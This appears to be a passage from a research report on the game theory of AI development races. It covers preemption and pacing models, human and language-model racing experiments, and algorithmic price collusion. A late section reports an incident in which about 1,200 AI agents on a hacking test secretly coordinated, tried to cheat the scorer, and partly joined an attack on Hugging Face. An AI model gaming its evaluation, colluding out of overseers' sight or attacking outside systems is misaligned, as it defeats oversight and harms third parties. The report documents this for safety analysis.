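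*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds, arguing that racing has more downsides and fewer benefits than its supporters believe, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. A one-shot model can't represent this last effect directly, because neither player sees the other's choice in time to respond. The effect can still matter before the players choose, if a government convinces its rival that restraint is pointless by announcing a race.

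### Lead, harm and risk

Which game the race resembles depends partly on how much there is to gain from going fast. That gain depends on how much going fast improves the chance of being first, and on how much better it is to be first than second. In the illustration's prisoner's dilemma, suppose that going fast alone raised the chance of winning only to 60%. Its payoff would then be 0.37 instead of 0.75, which is less than the 0.5 from mutual care, and with the same 5% risk the game would be a stag hunt.

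Nobody has observed a lead of the kind Aschenbrenner describes, so arguments about its size rest mostly on theory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the dispute. Some analysts think a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. But an exaggerated belief in a decisive lead is enough to start a race, because players act on the payoffs they expect.

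The second quantity is the shared harm, including how much of it a second racer adds. The models differ on how much that is because their creators picture different disasters. A second project adds little harm if the first superintelligence to escape control takes over at once, but every careless project adds some if the danger comes from accidents or from criminals misusing the technology. Harm may also fall unequally. Abraham and colleagues note that one country might be able to push more of the risk onto others, which would weaken its reasons for restraint.

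People also disagree about how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might value winning nearly as much as they fear disaster, which would push the threshold towards Ash's 50%.

Beliefs about the risk itself vary at least as much. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put it at 10% or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is not zero. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. They also quote a review from the same year, according to which it is hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

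Calculation may not settle the matter. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, would have stopped if the risk had been above about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn regards that precision as fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the scientists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers calculated, because they wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients was nearly inert.

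The two-player models described here mostly assume that both players agree on the risk. Suppose instead that one developer in the illustration puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, and each thinks it is the same whether one or both go fast. The first sees a prisoner's dilemma and goes fast. The second sees a stag hunt, but if it knows what the first believes, it goes fast too, even though by its own estimate racing brings an expected loss of 0.4. Making the second developer more worried would change nothing, so new evidence about the risk would help only if it persuaded the first developer that the risk is higher.

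## Races that unfold over time

In a one-shot model, neither developer can respond to the other's choice, whereas real developers watch each other for years and can change course. Two recent papers add time to the model and reach opposite conclusions. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, finds that the size of a shared catastrophe does not restrain the players. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a large enough risk can lead two profit-seeking firms to slow down without a government forcing them to.

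### A race to deploy first

In Tan's model, two players are developing AGI, and the game ends when one of them deploys it. That player, the leader, pays a cost *C*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and the leader collects a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each player *D*. In the simplest case, the follower gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are

leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *C*

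follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

Leading is better than following if the first payoff exceeds the second. The disaster term appears in both, so it cancels out, which leaves *πV* > *C*, or

*V* > *C*/*π*.

This is the preemption threshold. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the leader's payoff must also be above 0, which requires

*V* > (*C* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Tan calls this the survival threshold. Suppose the cost is 1, the AI is safe with probability 0.5, and a disaster costs each player 10. The preemption threshold is then 1/0.5 = 2, and the survival threshold is (1 + 5)/0.5 = 12.

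| Value of the prize | Leader gets | Follower gets | Each gets if nobody deploys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 22 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

When the prize is between 2 and 12, a player would rather lead than follow, even though leading brings an expected loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Someone who cared about both players equally would wait until the prize reached 22, when the leader's gain first makes up for the follower's loss.

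Tan's third proposition, that the suicide region grows with the cost of disaster *D*, is correct, but its formula has the wrong sign. In the example, the preemption threshold stays at 2 and the survival threshold is 2 + *D*, so the region is *D* wide. The paper subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold and claims that the result rises with *D*, but the result is −*D*, which falls as *D* rises. Reversing the subtraction fixes the formula.

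The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters, because the leader can enjoy the prize only if the AI is safe. If *π* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the preemption threshold would rise from 2 to 4. Some people expect "warning shots", or smaller disasters, to shock the players into cooperating. A warning shot could also convince players that their systems are less safe than they had thought, which would delay deployment even in Tan's model. This weakens Tan's prediction that warning shots would not slow the race, which rests on the argument that they would only raise the players' estimate of *D*.

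### If nobody deploys

Comparing leading with following makes sense for a player who is sure the rival will deploy, but it leaves out the possibility that both wait. When the prize is worth 6, waiting together gives each player 0, which is better than −3 for leading or −5 for following. If both try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect −4.

| | Other waits | Other deploys |
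| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| Deploy | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a stag hunt. Waiting is best if the other player waits, and worth the risk if the chance of that is at least 25%. When the prize is worth between 12 and 22, deploying alone becomes profitable and the game turns into a prisoner's dilemma. So within the suicide region, the players race because they expect each other to race.

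Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading, because the two cases differ only in what the player expects to happen after holding back. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back can expect to survive, since the threat of retaliation also restrains its enemy. Tan therefore gives holding back a payoff of 0, which makes the threshold for a first strike rise with the cost of war. With the numbers above, the threshold would be 12 instead of 2.

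In Tan's model, waiting also makes the AI safer because research continues, though with diminishing returns. The comparison at a single moment leaves out this benefit. If one period of research makes the AI safe with probability 0.5, three periods raise that to 0.875. For a prize of 6, the leader's payoff would rise from −3 to 3 and the follower's from −5 to −1.25.

Still, the players may find it hard to wait if they expect the prize to keep growing. Suppose both know that somebody will deploy once the prize reaches 12. Each would then do better to deploy slightly earlier rather than risk coming second. But if both expect that, each should deploy even earlier, and so on until the prize is worth only 2. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the model describes a race already under way, whereas countries in the RAND report decide whether to start one. So the model shows what happens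 once neither player believes that the other will wait, but not that they must believe this.

### The saviour premium

So far, both players have been equally likely to build a safe AI. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it believes that the two AIs are safe with probabilities *π*₁ and *π*₂, it gains this much by leading instead of following:

*π*₁*V* − *C* + *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂).

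The last term is the "saviour premium", the value the player places on keeping a less careful rival from deploying first. The cost of a disaster no longer cancels out, but a higher cost makes the player more eager to deploy. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 40%. With a disaster cost of 10, the premium is 1, which equals the cost of deploying, so the player would rather lead than follow for any prize worth more than zero.

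If both players think they are the safer one, both will hurry, and at least one of them is wrong. By the same formula, a player who thinks its rival is safer has a reason to hold back. A player that puts its own chance of safety at 40% and its rival's at 50% would prefer to follow until the prize was worth 5, compared with 2.5 if it put both chances at 40%.

Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified taking part in the race partly by the danger of leaving it to others. But companies that want to race for profit would have reason to say the same thing, so the statements are weak evidence of how large the premium is. The premium, like the rest of the model, covers only the choice between leading and following, so a worried player might still prefer that nobody deploy.

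### Firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), rather than deciding once whether to deploy. A firm's capability is the total of its past development. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than full speed, and the level they have reached is the safety threshold.

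Disaster can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, stays the same or increases as that firm moves further ahead of safety. With a constant hazard of 0.8, disaster would arrive after 1/0.8 = 1.25 time units on average. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms count no other harm.

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate

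e^(*αA* − *βB*), with *α* greater than *β*.

If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, a firm that raises its capability by 0.1 increases its profits by about 22% and reduces its rival's by about 10%. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing, in which they stay level with the safety threshold once they have reached it together. They summarize the danger of racing with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the real one. If *R* is the value of that race per unit of current profit, the effective hazard is

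1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that number.

The main theorem covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the current state of safety, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan from any starting point. It divides the possibilities into three regimes.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms at the safety threshold forever.
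- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They measure how much profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If a firm alone slows development to half speed, the growth rate of its profits falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains 0.5, so the net reduction is 0.5. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile for each firm if it removes a hazard greater than 0.5.

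If *r* is 3, the two outcomes have these values, per unit of current profit, for firms that start level at the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Which are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

In the first row, both firms prefer to race, even though disaster is certain to come eventually. They have nothing to gain by agreeing to slow down, so this isn't a coordination failure between them, but it is a failure for everyone else who would suffer in the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace over a wider range of risks if they took other people's losses into account.

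Agreement between the firms doesn't guarantee safety at higher hazards either. If the firms can base their behaviour on the whole history of play and are patient enough, they can sometimes earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing, despite the risk of disaster.

### Why racing and pacing can both last

At a hazard of 0.8, both firms prefer pacing to racing, but either pattern can last. If, first, each firm had to choose once between racing forever and pacing forever, the model's formulas would give these payoffs.

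| | Other paces | Other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.263, 0.435 |
| Race | 0.435, 0.263 | 0.357, 0.357 |

This would be a prisoner's dilemma if the firms couldn't respond to each other. But they can see each other and respond immediately, so a firm that starts to race can't expect its rival to keep pacing. It should expect 0.357 from racing, not 0.435, and would do better by pacing, which gives 0.4. The ability to respond turns the game into a stag hunt, as it did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

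Racing persists for the same reason that hunting hare does. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other takes the lead and determines the risk, so the slower firm loses profits and is no safer. A firm that is ahead can do better, because it can hold the frontier at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader starts at the threshold with a small lead of 0.1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit if it races immediately, and 0.340 if it slows down but its rival races on after catching up. If both firms pace once they are level, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will then pace too.

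The firms' starting positions also matter. With a constant hazard of 0.8, a leader at the threshold would rather race forever than wait for its rival if its lead is more than about 0.17. Two level firms already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.10 time units. Otherwise they race, because during a pause they would lose too much growth and run too much risk from their existing systems. So even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms can still end up racing if they start to cooperate too late.

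The gap between rivals also matters in an earlier model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, but if being ahead is very valuable, the deal prevents a race only when the gap falls within a certain range.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping level with it. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.8. More patient firms are at least as inclined to pace as less patient ones. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

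### Hidden progress

Developers can see each other's released models but often can't see models still in development. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, until the firm deploys it. Before deployment, it brings no profit or risk.

If a firm secretly starts to race, its rival now takes *L* time units to notice. The rival then races too, but the cheater keeps its lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. To see when cheating benefits the firm, let *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, with a constant hazard of 0.8, and count time from when the cheater first deploys a secretly developed model.

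1. For the first *L* time units, the cheater's deployed capability grows at full speed and its rival's at half speed. Its profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After subtracting this from the discount rate and the hazard, which add up to 3.8, the value of each moment's profit shrinks at a rate of 2.3.
2. After that, the rival's deployed capability also grows at full speed. The cheater's profits now grow at a rate of only 1, so their value shrinks at a rate of 2.8.
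3. Cheating is therefore worth (1 − e^(−2.3*L*))/2.3 + e^(−2.3*L*)/2.8.
4. Pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.3*L*) is 0.448, which means *L* is about 0.35.

Pacing can last if progress stays hidden for no more than about 0.35 time units. At that limit, the cheater's lead makes its profits about 19% higher than if its rival were level with it. The limit depends heavily on the hazard.

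| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Firms therefore need the most transparency when the risk is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because they then have the least to lose from a race. If the hazard is at least 1, they would pace even if they could never see what their rivals were doing. If it is below 0.5, no amount of transparency is enough to make them pace. The model's time unit has no fixed length, so these figures can't be converted into months.

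Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to a firm's internal work, such as METR, could shorten the delay. METR tests AI systems and has also assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Those risks point to a weakness in this version of the model, because if an undeployed system can cause a disaster, the danger begins before anyone outside the firm can see it.

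### Why the models disagree

The models reach different results partly because they vary different things. Tan makes the disaster bigger and finds that this doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Fudenberg and Koh make the disaster more likely, and in their model the loss is always the firms' future profits. A more likely disaster also delays deployment in Tan's model, as the preemption threshold shows. But more of the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about how a rival can respond.

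In Tan's model, deployment is irreversible and ends the game, so the follower cannot punish the leader. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that speeds up gains an advantage only until its rival does the same. Irreversible choices can also discourage racing. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop developing but can never start again. Risk comes only from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, a firm whose rival had stopped would choose to stop too, so either can safely go first. A firm's restraint is believable because it can't resume the race later.

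This result depends on good information. In one of the paper's examples, racing forever is worth only 1.18 times current profit, compared with 10 times if both firms stop at once. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 time units on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Disaster would arrive after 1 time unit on average, so if one firm stopped alone, disaster would probably come before its rival noticed, and the firm would gain nothing by stopping.

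More transparency can also make cooperation harder before making it easier. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has about an 8% chance of being rational and will otherwise race whatever happens. With the same payoffs, two rational firms can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average. With faster news, each prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation becomes possible again once the average delay falls below about 0.56 time units, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

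Tan expects transparency to have mixed effects too. Reliable monitoring would calm the race as long as it showed that neither side was close to deployment. But if it showed that one side was nearly ready, the lagging side might rush out an unsafe system first.

The models also differ on whether a player's own restraint lowers the risk. In Tan's basic model it doesn't, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, restraint by the leader lowers the risk until the other firm catches up, and the reduction is permanent if the other firm then slows down too. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar effect in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should also slow down, and all may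 end up better off.

### Which assumptions fit AI development

Companies can change how fast they work, so the model with adjustable speeds better describes most current AI development. Tan's model would fit better if developers were approaching the kind of irreversible lead discussed earlier.

Firms see only part of their rivals' progress, because developers' internal systems are often ahead of what they have released. The version with hidden progress is therefore more realistic than the one in which firms see everything. Because of this hidden progress, two firms might both prefer pacing and still be unable to sustain it.

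A single developer that holds back can do little to reduce the risk if several others are close behind, unless the others slow down in response. Some developers say they would. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied, in a conversation that *Racing to Ruin* quotes. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. These answers fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. However, they don't commit either company to pausing, and a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to pause.

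Both models leave out some important difficulties. They have only two players, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the firms also agree about the danger and know exactly where the safety threshold is, while safety advances at the same rate no matter how much they spend on it. Real developers don't know where the threshold is. A firm that believed it was keeping pace with safety might already be past it, and two firms that disagreed about its location could each think the other had broken the agreement.

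## How people and AI models play these games

In the race models, players work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Researchers have begun to test how people and AI systems really play, mostly in short games for small stakes.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of strangers to act as companies racing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races should last nine rounds on average.

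The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Each round also paid a few points.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Only a player who won or tied the race could have a setback, and that player then lost everything earned in the race, while the rival lost nothing.

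The rules imply these payoffs in a nine-round race (calculated here).

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always race do slightly better than two who are always careful. At 60% or 90%, the racers do much worse. But even at 90%, a player needs just one Unsafe choice to beat a careful rival, who gets only 8.6 points.

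Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round onwards the rates were 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe, but it didn't. The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups.

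The rival's last move was a better predictor, though Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance. In one version, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

The effect is smaller in the preregistered statistical model. For a player who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of playing Unsafe next by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That model gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. Because the experimenters paired people at random, this adjustment may remove some of the influence the two players had on each other in earlier rounds.

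The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest version of the unplanned analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After other rounds, the estimated effect was close to zero or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the motive as fear of falling behind, but a trailing player already has a good reason to speed up under the rules, since a player who finishes half a step behind wins no prize.

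They also simulated a population whose members copy more successful strategies. If members reliably copy whatever earns more, the most common strategy at 90% is to start with Safe and then repeat the rival's last move, so nearly everyone stays Safe. But the people at 90% chose Unsafe more than half the time. The simulation fits their choices best when copying is so unreliable that a member who sees a strategy earning 50 points more adopts it only 62% of the time.

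### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play this game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe, alongside the human rates.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
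| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

These are all small or fast versions of their makers' models, but Pham and colleagues also tested two larger ones. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Given the payoffs above, that is what two players should do if they can count on each other to make the same choice.

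GPT-5.4 nano raced about as often as people did, but players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns, leaving out unusual cases. People showed all eleven, while GPT-5 nano followed one of three 95% of the time and Opus 5 always followed one of two. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it sets 340 different people against 60 records of the same model. But it matters if many companies hand their decisions to the same few models, because the companies' choices would then vary much less than if human managers made them.

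The models' choices also depended heavily on instructions. Pham and colleagues' prompts described each company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious level to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. We can therefore learn little from these results about any fixed attitude to risk within a model.

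A model can also give a sensible-looking answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they did not include in the comparison with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models may do much better.

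Pham and colleagues then ran races with three to five companies. If *k* of *N* companies choose Safe in a round, let

*D* = *k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*).

Each Safe company earns 4/*D* − 1 in that round, and each Unsafe company earns 6/*D*. With two companies, this gives the payoffs in the earlier table. The final prize is still 100, and companies that tie for first place share it.

| Number of companies | Each earns if all are Safe | Each earns if all are Unsafe |
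| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

In a larger group, more companies share the same benefit, while being careful still lowers each company's payoff by 1. So if the models race more then, the reason may be the lower payoffs rather than the extra rivals.

The models did not choose Unsafe steadily more or less often as the number of companies grew. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5 nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Pham and colleagues tested only those two models in these larger races, and ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

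Without a description of the executive, GPT-5 nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because a company that keeps choosing Unsafe tends to end up in the lead. A player's position in the human experiment also depends on that player's earlier choices, so the effect of position on risk-taking is hard to isolate there too.

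### Six games in realistic settings

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a wider range of games in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a public list of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Each model chose once for each side, without seeing the other side's choice.

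On average, the models reached the outcome with the largest total payoff for the two players 61% of the time.

| Game | Scenarios | Average rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination (both prefer the same match) | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
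| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| No conflict (best for each is best for both) | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

In battle of the sexes, the models coordinated slightly less often than two people would by each tossing a coin. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated almost every time, and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did.

Comparing the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt helps distinguish selfishness from mistrust. Gemini 3 Flash reached the jointly best outcome in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas but 85% of stag hunts, as a self-interested player would if it trusted its partner. GPT-5.2 did so in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31% of stag hunts, which suggests mistrust more than selfishness. An assurance contract might therefore help a pair of models like GPT-5.2 more than a pair like Gemini 3 Flash, which mainly needs enforcement.

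The way Cobben and colleagues presented the games also affected the models' choices. When they added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, the models reached the jointly best outcome less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and showed only the payoffs, the models reached the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. In coordination games with explicit payoffs, the models made matching choices 85% of the time, partly because they tended to pick the option listed first. Shuffling the options lowered the match rate by 10.5 percentage points.

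In a further test with six models, Cobben and colleagues added text describing one of five mechanisms: messages, binding contracts, penalties for breaking a contract, side payments, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. Without any mechanism, the models reached the jointly best outcome 62% of the time on average. The mediator raised this rate by 31 points, the most of the five, and contracts raised it by only 3.

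In chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. Promises that help in a stag hunt can therefore make outcomes worse in chicken.

The models only read descriptions of these mechanisms, so the results show how models respond to being told about a mediator, not how well a real one would work. The scores also count only the two players' payoffs, so two firms fixing prices would score well.

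### Cooperation at other people's expense

Pricing software can learn to overcharge without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. With no prior knowledge of the market, the programs learned by trial and error which prices were profitable. They consistently settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same before both gradually returned to high prices.

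The programs had thus learned to punish cheating, though more mildly than with permanent retaliation. But they needed hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds to learn this, far more than most real sellers could run as experiments.

Language models begin with much more knowledge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to their instructions greatly affected how high prices went.

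Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations and found that margins in duopolies rose only if both stations adopted pricing algorithms. The increase began about a year later, which fits the software gradually learning not to undercut its rival. The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

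In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. Flaws in the test made some of the tasks impossible to solve. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

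The agents tried to pass the test by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. They had discovered within hours a general way to cheat, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not included such a check, so much of the agents' later effort, including the attack, was based on a mistaken belief.

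The agents organized their cooperation well. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and the group developed conventions for claiming work and for stopping or vetoing it. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents recruited "sacrificial" volunteers, who ended their own attempts early to get information for the rest.

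The incentive to free ride should have made such sacrifices rare. The agents may have made them because most were copies of a single, unusually persistent OpenAI model. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also faced similar obstacles, and one agent's discovery could help all of them with little extra work, like the flood warning in the earlier example. Unlike players in a program equilibrium, they cooperated without reading each other's code. However, the investigation did not test why they helped each other so willingly.

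The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI limited the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The 1,200 agents were also a small share of all those OpenAI ran, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would cooperate like this if they had the chance.

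### From games to laboratories, states and deployed agents

The human experiment tested individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5, whereas AI companies and governments have advisers, regulators and reputations to protect. The players also couldn't talk to each other or make agreements. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking compared with developing the technology alone.

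The experiment is more useful as a check on the assumptions behind the race models. People seem to respond to what their rivals do, as the firms do in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. But they raced as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, even though the higher risk cut the payoff from mutual racing from 27.2 to 6.8. This casts some doubt on the idea that greater danger alone will persuade competitors to slow down, though a company with more time and better analysts might react more strongly. The experiment cannot test Tan's claim that the size of a shared disaster cancels out, because each player's setback was private.

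GT-HarmBench is more directly relevant to governments, because officials may ask AI models for advice in a crisis. The models are sensitive to wording, so the average of 61% would probably not carry over to real consultations. As a precaution, officials could describe the same decision in several ways, with and without numbers, and treat the advice with suspicion if it changes.

The main weakness of these games as evidence about deployed agents is that the experimenter lists the available actions in advance. In the July incident, the most important action was contacting the other agents, which OpenAI had not meant to be possible. A model's choices between Safe and Unsafe are weak evidence of whether it would look for such an option during days of unsupervised work.

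A high cooperation score isn't necessarily reassuring either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information, divided up work and made sacrifices for one another, which would count as successful cooperation in a game that included only them. Researchers could add an outsider to the game and check whether the agents still cooperate when doing so benefits them but harms the outsider.

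## Agreements to slow AI development

In several of the race models, rivals can hold back together if each sees what the others are doing and can respond in time. Developers and states could try to reach that outcome by agreement. They would have to decide whom the agreement binds, what it limits, how to detect cheating, and how to respond.

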